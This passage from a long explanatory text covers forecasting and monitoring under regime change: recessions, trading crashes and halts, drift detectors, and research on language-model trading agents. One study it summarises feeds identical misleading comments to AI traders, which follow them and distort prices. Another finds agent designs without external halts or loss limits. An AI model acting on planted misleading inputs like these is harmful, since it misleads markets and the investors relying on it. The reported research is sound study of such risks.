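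Attempts to predict recessions did worse than attempts to recognise them. James Stock and Mark Watson began publishing monthly recession probabilities in 1988, with excellent results on past data. Hamilton recounts that their forecasting index missed the 1990–91 recession entirely. It relied partly on the gap between interest rates on company debt and on Treasury bills, which had widened sharply before each earlier recession but barely moved before this one. Their index of current conditions did signal the recession by November 1990. On 20 August 2008, a later model based on interest rates gave a 10% chance of recession within a year, when the economy had already been in one for eight months.

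Hamilton suggests that such failures may be unavoidable. If firms and the central bank could see a recession coming, firms would cut their inventories, the bank would lower interest rates, and the recession would probably not happen. This resembles the Lucas critique, except that behaviour changes in response to a forecast rather than a policy.

### Forecasts that recover without an alarm

From the 1990s the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argued that economic forecasts fail badly mainly when the average level of a series shifts, and that a forecaster who cannot detect the shift in time can still use a method that recovers from it quickly. One such method estimates the average from a short window of recent data. Another, called *intercept correction*, adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast.

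Lucas observed that forecasters in the 1970s rarely used data from before 1947. When an equation's predictions had been too high for several periods, they lowered its constant term by the average error. He credited this adjustment with making the Wharton group's issued forecasts better than those from its published model.

The table shows what these methods gain and lose under Hamilton's settings, giving the typical (root-mean-square) error of three forecasts in percentage points. It assumes that growth falls permanently from an average of 3.9% to −1.5%, that the quarters vary independently around those averages, and that each figure is available before the next forecast. Correcting the fixed forecast by its entire latest error gives the same forecast as repeating the last figure.

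| Forecast | Quiet times | 1st quarter after the fall | 2nd quarter | 5th quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3.9% | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Average of the last four quarters | 3.6 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Last quarter's figure | 4.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

None of the methods helps in the first quarter, because no data from the new regime exist yet. After that, forecasts based on the last figure recover at once, while those based on the four-quarter average take a year. In quiet times, using the average lowers accuracy by 12% and using the last figure lowers it by 41%, because both carry noise from recent quarters into the forecast. Correcting for only part of the latest error reduces this loss of accuracy but slows the recovery.

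Whether adapting the forecast reduces error depends on how long regimes last. In Hamilton's model a recession lasts just over three quarters on average, so the four-quarter average is usually still adjusting when the economy switches back. Over many complete cycles, the fixed forecast, which ignores recessions, has the smallest typical error at 3.8 points, compared with 4.0 for the four-quarter average and 4.8 for the last figure. If the fall were permanent, the fixed forecast would be less accurate than the other two in every quarter after the first.

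The size of the shift also matters, because repeating the last figure beats an outdated average only when the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. At the bank that checks 200 decisions a day, the measured error rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of between 1.5 and 2 percentage points. Yesterday's measured rate is therefore a better forecast of today's than the old 5% if the true rate has risen to 8%, but a worse one if it has risen only to 6%, even if that rise is permanent.

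Late outcomes delay these methods just as they delay CUSUM. Correcting a forecast also does not change the operating rules. The bank would have a better estimate of tomorrow's error rate but would still have to decide whether to change its threshold. Lucas warned that good short-term forecasts are no evidence of how people will respond if the threshold changes.

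## Since 1987: automated trading when markets change

Economists using Hamilton's index can wait three months for another GDP figure before declaring a recession. A trading program applies its rule within seconds, and its orders change the prices it uses for its next trades. In 1987, 2007 and 2010, trading rules that had worked well for years caused or deepened large losses in this way.

### October 1987: selling by formula

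Portfolio insurance was a formula that limited a pension fund's losses by selling stocks as they fell. In a simple version, a fund worth 100 sets a floor of 70 and keeps three times the difference, or 90, in stocks. If stocks fall 10%, the stocks are worth 81, the fund is worth 91, and the difference shrinks to 21. The fund can now hold only 63 in stocks, so it has to sell 18, a fifth of its original stock holding.

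The formula assumed that somebody would buy those stocks at close to the last price. That assumption was safe for the first few funds, but by October 1987 such formulas governed $60–90 billion of shares. As in the Lucas critique, widespread use of the formula had changed the market in which it worked. In a working paper that August, the economist Sanford Grossman had warned that nobody could tell how many investors planned to sell if prices fell, because the plans existed only inside their formulas.

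A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady later reconstructed the sales. The market fell about 10% in the three days to Friday 16 October. Under their formulas, the funds should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday they sold about $6 billion more, mostly through futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date), and the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. US stocks lost about $1 trillion over those four trading days.

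People noticed the 1987 crash immediately, but the task force did not explain it until January 1988, and economists still dispute how much portfolio insurance contributed. Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that prices had fallen sharply almost everywhere. The US fall was among the smallest in 23 countries, even though portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice.

### August 2007: many funds with the same positions

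By 2007 many hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors, used statistical models to pick stocks. They bought the stocks their models rated highly and *shorted* the others, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A fall in the whole market hardly affected these funds, because gains on the shorted stocks offset losses on the stocks they owned. The funds cut their positions after large losses. This rule relied on one fund's sales not causing losses at the others.

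In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing stocks and shorts the best. Its average daily return had shrunk from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, which encouraged funds to borrow more. In the week of 6 August, with $8 of positions for each dollar of capital, the strategy lost 4.6% on Tuesday, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, then gained 23.7% on Friday. A fund that kept its positions through Friday would have ended those four days down about 7%, while one that sold everything on Thursday evening would have lost a quarter of its capital.

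In Khandani and Lo's account, at least one large fund sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. The sales pushed down the stocks that similar funds owned and pushed up the ones they had shorted, so those funds sold too. Khandani and Lo published their paper within about six weeks, but they inferred all this from prices because they could not see the funds' positions. In 2011 they published further evidence that the selling had begun in July. A monitor of the general market would have missed the event at first, because the S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday.

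### May 2010: selling by volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set its program to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers.

That day it did not. High-frequency traders, whose programs usually hold a position only briefly, bought some of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. In one 14-second span they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished selling in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

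At its lowest, the Dow was down about 9% on the day. The fall erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, most of which returned within half an hour. The two US market regulators published their explanation on 30 September, almost five months later. CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the program had made up less than 9% of the volume while it ran. In 2015 US prosecutors added another possible cause when they charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

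A five-second trading pause stopped the fall in the futures market. CME's software triggered it at 2:45 p.m. because the next trades would have moved the price too far. The software had no information about who was selling or why. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

### Halting trading without knowing the cause

A rule like CME's compares a measurement, such as a price change, with a fixed limit. It doesn't require an estimate of the new regime, so it can take effect before anyone has worked out what is wrong. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 pauses all stock trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall can pause it again, and a 20% fall ends the trading day.

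A system called Limit Up–Limit Down has set price bands for single stocks since 2013. A large stock cannot trade more than 5% away from its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Since 2011, brokers have also had to apply limits on price, order size and client credit before an order reaches an exchange.

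A *kill switch* blocks all of a firm's orders at once. The broker Knight Capital lacked adequate controls of this kind on 1 August 2012, when an incomplete software update caused its system to send millions of unintended orders, which cost the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which reactivated old code there and made the errors worse. With a kill switch, they could have stopped the losses before looking for the cause.

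A halt can also do harm if traders see it coming. On 4 January 2016 China began pausing trading for 15 minutes if its main index, the CSI 300, fell 5%, and closing the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both limits that day. It reached both again on 7 January, hitting the second after only a minute or two of trading following the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

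Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described the danger in a theoretical model in 1994. Suppose the index is down 6% and the market will close if the fall reaches 7%. An investor who needs cash by the evening can sell now, or wait for a better price and risk the market closing first. Many will sell now, and their sales push the index closer to the 7% limit. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The magnet effect seems to depend on the design of the halt. Trading halted across US markets four times in March 2020, and an industry working group found no significant magnet effect. One likely reason is that the second US limit is six percentage points beyond the first, while China's was only two. After China's first pause, traders knew the market was already close to the second limit.

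### Language models that trade

Trading programs increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose what to buy and sell. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites the broker Robinhood's figure of more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. The survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most evidence on how such agents carry out orders still comes from replays of past markets or dry runs.

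Replays are less reliable for testing language models, which may have been trained on accounts of what happened next. Testers can avoid this by using only dates after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the point at which its training data end. But *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) points out that this leaves a shorter test period with every new model. That period may contain only one market regime.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models over three periods: the full years 2020 and 2022, and 2 January to 11 November 2026. Every fifth trading day, each model received prices, news and its current holdings, and chose among 56 large US stocks. The table shows average returns from the runs that hid company names and dates. All six models could have learned about 2020 and 2022 in training, so the only results free of that problem are those for three models in the 2026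 column.

| Trader | 2026 rally | 2022 falling market | 2020 crash and rebound | 2026 period after cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% | Partly |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% | Partly |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% | Partly |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% | Yes |
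| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% | – |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% | – |

The agents' smaller losses in 2022 came mostly from holding cash rather than from skill at handling a falling market. On an average day that year, they had only 44% of their money in stocks. Once Wang adjusted for exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks, no run showed statistically significant skill at picking stocks. This doesn't rule out modest skill, because an advantage would have to be roughly 14 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance in a single year. The ranking of the models is also unreliable, because repeating a run with the same model but a different random seed changed the return by an average of 5.2 percentage points, and the three Claude models ran only once in each period.

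In 2020 the agents changed their positions at the wrong times. Stocks made up 69% of their portfolios when the market peaked on 19 February, but only 14% when it reached its lowest point on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had raised the share only to 42%. Each prompt included a regime label, such as "risk-off", and the readings behind it. News did not help the agents sell stocks sooner. In a separate experiment with two of the models, agents that saw headlines lost 16.6% between the peak and the low, compared with 15.9% for those that did not.

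Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna could recall some past stock movements but forecast no better when it saw the companies' real names. Its answers about how individual stocks had moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for movements after its training cutoff. Recall might affect forecasts more with another model or a differently worded prompt.

The agents followed explicit rules reliably. An instruction to keep at least 30% in cash when the label was "uncertain" or "risk-off" cut Luna's share in stocks by 30.3 points, and its largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. The instruction depends on a correct and timely label, so it doesn't remove the need to detect regime changes. The trend-following rule in the table needs no label, but much of its 67.4% return in 2020 came from the choice of stocks. Wang used companies that are large today, and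 holding equal amounts of them all would have earned 40.1%.

### Changing the agents' weights with the regime

A system can give several agents more or less influence as the regime changes, instead of instructing one model. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for 13 crypto assets. One agent reads prices, another reads blockchain activity, and a third reads economic data and public sentiment. The system collects a portfolio from each agent, each pair and all three together. It then credits each agent with its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of the average improvement the agent brings when it joins the others.

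To find the regime, the system divides the market's return over the past 30 days by its volatility and converts the result to a score between −1 and 1. It classifies the market as rising if the score is above 0.3, falling if it is below −0.3, and "volatile" if it is in between. The system also uses the score to adjust the agents' weights. If all three agents have earned equal credit, the price agent gets 50% of the weight and the economic agent 20% at a score of 1, and these shares are reversed at −1.

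A score based on 30 days of returns is bound to lag when the market reverses. If the market rises 1% a day for a month and then falls 1% a day, the score takes 15 days of losses to reach zero. A check that halves the score when the latest seven days contradict the longer trend can lower it sooner, but it can't turn a positive score negative.

In a backtest from March 2023 to December 2025 without trading costs, the system returned 440% on average, compared with 271% for holding bitcoin. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its volatility, was 1.51, compared with 1.23 for bitcoin. But the system traded so much that a cost of 0.1% per trade lowered its ratio to 1.23, the same as bitcoin's.

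The regime weights also contributed very little to the result. Removing them lowered the Sharpe ratio by 0.022, while removing a rule that sets how much cash to hold lowered it by 0.157. The credit system as a whole raised the ratio by 0.137 compared with equal weights.

The test is also open to doubt. Pei and colleagues state that they fixed all settings beforehand, but they justify a minimum bitcoin holding in volatile markets by citing returns of +40.9% for bitcoin and −8.5% for the alternative, which match the returns in the test period. Changing the minimum by up to 30% made little difference, so this rule alone probably didn't produce the result. The team did not test how much its language models had memorized about 2023–2025, and the backtest covers only one period in one market. The backtest is therefore weak evidence that detecting the regime improves trading.

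### When many investors use the same model

The funds of August 2007 didn't need to copy each other to sell together, because their models had led them to similar positions. Language models could have the same effect on a larger scale. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a team that includes Andrew Lo, separated each AI trader's orders into a response to mispricing and a remainder. If N traders' remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

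(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. When seven models answered 64 market scenarios, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. The average of a hundred such traders would therefore still have a variance of about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if they were independent.

More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds generally, investors can't remove the risk by choosing different AI providers. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the 21 pairs compared all come from seven models and so are not independent.

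The team then simulated a market in which a stock's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each simulation used one language model, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of AI traders rose, the price followed the true value more closely. The AI traders' similar behavior helped as long as the information they shared was accurate.

It became harmful when every AI trader received the same misleading comments, which said the displayed estimate of the stock's value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions. The simulated market was also much simpler than a real one, with one stock and no traders who adapted to the error.

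Experiments on herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others, are more reassuring. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time. Finance professionals had done so 46–51% of the time. But traders who never copy each other can still act alike if they use the same model and read the same news. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), nobody has yet tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

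### Halts for AI traders

Wang and Saxena examined whether 15 academic designs for trading agents had the kind of controls that exchanges and brokers adopted after earlier crises. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, which takes over four minutes per decision in one popular design. None of the seven published code releases enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Most of these are research prototypes that cannot send real orders, so the lack of controls becomes dangerous only if somebody connects one to a brokerage account without adding them.

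To measure the possible damage, the researchers recorded how three language models responded to price falls and to a fake headline about a fraud investigation. They then simulated hundreds of traders with the same responses, each holding 300 shares of a stock worth $100. The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 traders based on a DeepSeek model.

| Controls | Fake headline | Moderate selling by others | Crash like that of 2010 |
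|---|---|---|---|
| No AI traders | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| AI traders, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Ten-minute freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Trading stop for agents that lose 3% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |

The freeze starts when the price falls by more than three times its normal variation within a minute. It works equally well for a hoax and a real sale because it depends only on the price. Having the agents decide every minute instead of every four minutes had the opposite effect, deepening the 2010-style crash to 35.9%.

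The action a limit triggers matters as much as the level at which it is set. The 3% limit in the table stops an agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena instead made agents sell their shares at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulations, because each round of sales pushed more agents past the limit. Portfolio insurance creates the same feedback.

In 300 simulations with 200 or 400 agents, the exchanges' existing price bands, called Limit Up–Limit Down, never paused trading and did not stop the headline crashes. The bands are set around a five-minute average price. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, and the bands moved down too. A bank that keeps updating its reference data can miss a gradual change for the same reason.

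A drawback of freezes is that the agents' own trades can trigger them in quiet markets. With 400 DeepSeek agents, this happened about once every 100 minutes. Raising the limit from three to five times the normal variation reduced the frequency to once every five hours. The combined controls still kept each crash within 1.5 percentage points of its size without AI traders.

The freeze may work better in the simulation than it would in practice. The simulation includes traders who always buy when the price is below $100, so their buying can bring the price back up after a freeze. In August 2007 and May 2010, many of the firms that normally bought in a falling market withdrew.

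## Since 1996: drift detection in machine learning and the wait for outcomes

A trading halt gives people time to react, but the model behind the trades still reflects the old market. Since the 1990s, machine-learning researchers have looked for ways to decide when to discard a model's old data and retrain it. Their early methods assumed that the correct answer arrives right after each prediction, but a bank may wait months to learn which payments were fraudulent.

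*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) attributes many changes to a hidden context, a circumstance that affects the right answer but doesn't appear in the data. Its FLORA algorithms learn from a window of recent examples. A narrow window holds too few examples for a stable rule, while a wide one slows the reaction to a change. One version, FLORA2, therefore shrinks its window by 20% when accuracy is low and falling, or when its rules suddenly become much more complicated. FLORA3 stores old rules and tries them again if an earlier context seems to have returned, which would suit a bank that sees the same shopping rush every December.

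### Two detectors that monitor errors

In 2004 Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After i predictions, of which a share p_i were wrong, it computes the standard deviation

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

DDM stores the values of p_i and s_i from when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, and declares a drift at p_min + 3s_min. The system then trains a new model on the examples since the warning. If p_i + s_i falls back before reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

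On one artificial dataset, DDM cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. Simpler linear models improved much less, and on some datasets not at all. On the Australian electricity records, a decision tree trained on the period that DDM selected had an error rate of 10.4% for the final day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the earlier data. None of the 134 training periods that the researchers tried with hindsight did better. DDM raised no alarm on Adult, a census dataset from a single point in time.

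DDM detects changes more slowly the longer it has run, because p_i averages over the whole history. The bank that checks 200 decisions a day normally finds 5% wrong. If the rate rises to 8% after 10,000 outcomes at exactly 5%, DDM needs about 1,740 more outcomes to declare a drift, or nearly nine days. After 100,000 outcomes at 5%, it needs about 4,840, or 24 days. CUSUM, the running sum from 1954, needs about 690 in both cases if the bank has tuned it for this change.

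A new model has the opposite problem, because there is a 21% chance that its first 30 outcomes contain no errors. Both p_min and s_min are then zero, and the next error triggers an alarm.

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which avoids averaging over an ever-longer history by adjusting the length of its window to the data. The user therefore doesn't have to guess how long a regime will last. According to scikit-multiflow's manual page *skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN*, ADWIN splits the window into an older and a newer part at different points and compares the average error in the two parts. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, it reports a change and discards the older part. Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on how often ADWIN raises false alarms and misses changes.

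Small changes still take a long time to detect. According to *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), the number of outcomes ADWIN needs scales with the inverse square of the change in the error rate. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would therefore take about nine times as many outcomes as detecting a rise from 5% to 8%. ADWIN also runs its test only at intervals, such as every 32 outcomes, which would delay detection at the bank by a few hours at most.

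The model a detector monitors can matter as much as the detector. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) illustrate this in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* with gradual changes in artificial data. With a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, DDM raised a false alarm about every 238,000 predictions and missed 70% of the changes. ADWIN raised one about every 9,700 and missed 40%. With a decision tree instead, DDM raised a false alarm about every 1,400 predictions. A bank therefore can't rely on a published false-alarm rate and has to measure it on its own model.

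### Three tests for changed inputs

A bank can compare today's payments with *reference data*, a sample from normal operation, without waiting for any outcomes. Credit-risk teams popularised the *population stability index* (PSI) for this purpose, as Arize's *What Is Population Stability Index (PSI)?* notes. It sorts the values of a feature into bins and adds up

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) ln(a_i/e_i)

where a_i is the share of current payments in bin i and e_i is the share in the reference data.

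If 60% of payments used to be under €50 and 50% are now, the PSI with two bins is about 0.04. The share would have to fall to about 38% for the PSI to reach 0.2, a common alarm threshold. Another convention treats values below 0.10 as a small shift and values above 0.25 as a reason to act. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use these limits without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real shifts.

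The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test* does take sample size into account. It compares the share of payments below each amount in the two samples and takes the largest gap. In the example, that gap is at least 10 percentage points. With a very large reference sample and 200 new payments, a gap of 9.6 points is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a gap that large at most 5% of the time. With 50,000 new payments, a gap of 0.6 points is significant.

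The PSI and the KS test therefore fail in different ways. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) warns that fixed PSI thresholds trigger too many model rebuilds when samples are small and too few when they are large. The KS test has a stable false-alarm rate, but a large bank using it will find almost every feature significantly different every day, even if the differences are too small to affect the model.

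Both methods examine one feature at a time. A *kernel two-sample test* compares whole payments, using a function, the kernel, that scores how similar any two are. The best-known version, *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), takes the average similarity between pairs of old payments, adds the average between pairs of new ones, and subtracts twice the average between an old and a new one. The result is near zero if nothing has changed. To find out how large the result could be by chance, the software shuffles the old and new payments together many times and repeats the calculation. The test can in principle detect that large purchases have moved from day to night, even if the overall distributions of amounts and times haven't changed.

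### Thirty days without a change

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five input monitors on Adult, the census dataset on which DDM had raised no alarm. On each of 30 simulated days, every monitor compared a new random sample of the data with a fixed reference sample. Singh then gradually shifted one of the 14 features, age, over ten days, using 200 samples a day. The table gives averages over five repetitions. LSDD is another kernel method, and the classifier is trained to tell old data from new.

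| Monitor | Alarms in 30 unchanged days, 50 samples a day | 100 a day | 200 a day | Drift days with an alarm, 5-year shift | 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Sampling noise explains much of the PSI's failure at 50 samples. When nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, a PSI with ten bins averages about 9 divided by the number of new samples. At 50 samples that is 0.18, just under the threshold of 0.2. A single feature then exceeds the threshold on about a third of days, and at least one of 14 features exceeds it almost every day. At 100 samples, the same calculation gives alarms on about seven days, but Singh counted 29. Rare categories that leave some bins nearly empty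 may explain the other alarms.

MMD never raised an alarm during the drift, even when ages had shifted by 20 years. Singh used the default kernel, which measures similarity over all 14 features at once, so a change in one of them can go undetected. LSDD, another kernel method, found most of the large shifts, so MMD's failure doesn't count against kernel methods in general. The experiment covers only one dataset and one shifted feature, and a change in how several features combine might have favoured MMD.

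Frequent false alarms lead to *alarm fatigue*, in which engineers start to ignore the alerts or switch them off. If a bank tests 50 features every day at the 5% level, it should expect about 900 false alarms a year. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so the bank tests each feature at 0.1% and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. The correction also makes the monitor less sensitive, so with 200 payments the KS test needs a gap of 13.8 points instead of 9.6 to raise an alarm.

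Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without it. The KS counts are also surprisingly low, since a test at the 5% level should flag about 1.5 of 30 unchanged days even for one continuous feature. The PSI's sensitivity to sample size is much better supported than either of these results.

### How much data to collect first

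A bank can reduce false alarms by collecting more payments before each comparison, but for a type of shop with 50 payments a day, a sample of 200 takes four days to fill. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images. Larger windows generally caught more shifts, though one of the tests was already reliable with 16 images. They timed the computation but not the collection of images, which depends on how fast the images arrive.

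*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for error detectors, in which large windows can miss rapid changes and small windows can miss gradual ones. The comparison period also matters, because December's payments may differ sharply from November's but closely match those of the previous December. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) calls drift detection "ill-posed" in its subtitle.

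### Relevant but late, or immediate but ambiguous

Now suppose the bank learns the outcome of each payment after 60 days. It runs an input monitor and a CUSUM chart that needs 3.4 days of outcomes to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%.

| What happens | Input monitor | Error monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Customers shop abroad more, at no greater risk | Alarm within days | No alarm if the model handles foreign payments equally well |
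| Fraudsters imitate ordinary payments, and errors rise to 8% | No alarm | Alarm after about 63 days |
| The same attack, but it stops after 30 days | No alarm | Alarm about 33 days after the attack has ended |

In the second case, the payments the bank checks, 200 a day, would contain about 380 extra errors by the time of the alarm, compared with 21 if outcomes arrived immediately.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured both sides of this dilemma on artificial streams of 20,000 examples, with ten runs for each kind of change. A monitor that used only inputs detected the input shift after 1,000 examples but missed every concept shift, which no such monitor can detect when the inputs stay the same. DDM detected nearly all the changes but raised alarms in 80% of the runs with no change.

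Oda also measured the consequences of responding wrongly to a shift. After a concept shift, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% in one type of stream. After a harmless input shift, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. The bank would need ten days of checks to get that many labelled examples.

To tell the two cases apart, Oda trained one classifier to distinguish old examples from new ones by their inputs, and a second that also received the outcomes. If the second classifier does better, P(Y|X) has changed. The monitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. It identified every change correctly, but needed 500 to 1,650 examples. It must still wait for outcomes to detect a concept shift. Detection took 1,300 examples without a label delay, 2,300 with a delay of 1,000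 examples, and 3,300 with a delay of 2,000. The delays did not slow the detection of input shifts.

### What late outcomes do to an alarm

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) studied a model that predicts whether technology workers have sought treatment for a mental-health condition. In their simulation, people whose condition interfered with their work gradually became less likely to seek treatment, while the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%.

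None of the input monitors gave a reliable alarm. One tracked the largest shift among 22 features and passed its limit at 14 of 21 steps, including some before the model became noticeably worse. An error detector with immediate labels first fired after about 10 days. With labels a week late it fired after about 17 days, and with labels a month late it never fired.

The simulation covered only about 34 days, so it ended before the month-late alarm was due, around day 40. The alarm would presumably have come if the run had continued. The simulation still shows how much predictions can worsen before an alarm, since the share of positive predictions that were correct had already fallen below the researchers' safety limit of 70% by the end of the run.

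A late alarm can also lead to the wrong repair. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time the old concept takes to give way to the new one. At a ratio of 0.25, labels arrive while the concept that produced them still applies, but at a ratio of 2 they arrive after it has disappeared. If fraudsters change their method over 30 days and outcomes take 60 days to arrive, the ratio is 2, and the bank will retrain its model on a kind of fraud that has already gone.

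However, getting outcomes sooner doesn't always help. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a system that chooses between retraining, alerting and rolling back. Removing an 800-step delay in outcomes improved the system's overall score by 1,796 points on one group of data streams, but lowered it by 21,179 on INSECTS, a standard set of insect-sensor recordings. The effect of delay depends on the data and on what the system does after an alarm.

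Some outcomes never arrive. If the bank blocks a payment, it usually can't find out whether the payment was fraudulent. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria simulated a lender that learns the outcomes of only 10% of the cases its model flags. The model's *recall*, the share of actual positives that it catches, appeared 43 percentage points too low on average when calculated from the available outcomes, because these included all the positives it had overlooked but lacked most of those it had caught.

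Filling the gaps with the model's own estimated probabilities reduced this bias to about one point, but on real card-fraud data with simulated delays, the same correction left recall about 14 points too low. An error monitor can therefore mismeasure a model's current performance even before anything changes.

### When only the share of fraud changes

Error detectors also raise alarms when the model is as good as ever at telling the two classes apart. Under *label shift*, the share of positive cases changes, but positive and negative cases each look the same as before. Suppose a model catches 90% of positives and correctly clears 70% of negatives. If positives fall from 50% to 10% of all cases, its error rate rises from 20% to 28%, because more of the cases are negatives, which it gets wrong more often.

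Prati and de Faria ran DDM on simulated streams with a model of this kind. In the worst setting, label shift raised the probability of an alarm by 70 percentage points compared with an unchanged stream. They avoided the problem by tracking separate error rates for positives and negatives, each with its own memory. Over 144 combinations of settings, label shift added no false alarms on average.

Whether DDM's alarms were false depends on how the bank would respond to them. Label shift changes P(Y|X), as in the Bitcoin case, so the bank might need a new alert threshold, but retraining the model to separate the classes better would be a waste.

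Separate monitoring also requires enough positives. In the simulations, the chance of detecting a 20-point drop in recall was 19% with about 25 positives after the change and 85% with about 250. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, checking 200 random payments a day would take about two months to find 25 frauds and about 20 months to find 250.

The method was less successful on real data in its original order. Prati and de Faria set the alarm thresholds on shuffled versions of the electricity records and a set of airline delays, so that 5% of runs would produce a false alarm. With the records back in order, between 68% and 99% of runs produced an alarm, although the researchers had introduced no change. Some of the extra alarms came from similar cases arriving close together, and the rest from real changes in the electricity market and in air travel. Thresholds high enough to prevent these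 alarms also left the detector almost unable to detect the errors that the researchers added.

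## 2020–2022: deployed models in the pandemic and the housing market

Researchers tested most of these detectors on changes they had created themselves. In early 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic changed the data for many deployed models at once, and this was obvious without a detector. It was harder to work out which models still gave usable answers and what should replace the rest.

### Shops and banks in 2020

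A model that orders stock relies on next week's customers wanting roughly what recent customers bought. Heaven (2020), in *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models*, reported that at the end of February, products related to Covid took less than a week to fill the top ten Amazon searches in several countries. Futurism, citing the same article, recounts that one online retailer found its AI ordering stock that no longer matched its sales. Some companies responded by having staff spend more time steering their algorithms by hand.

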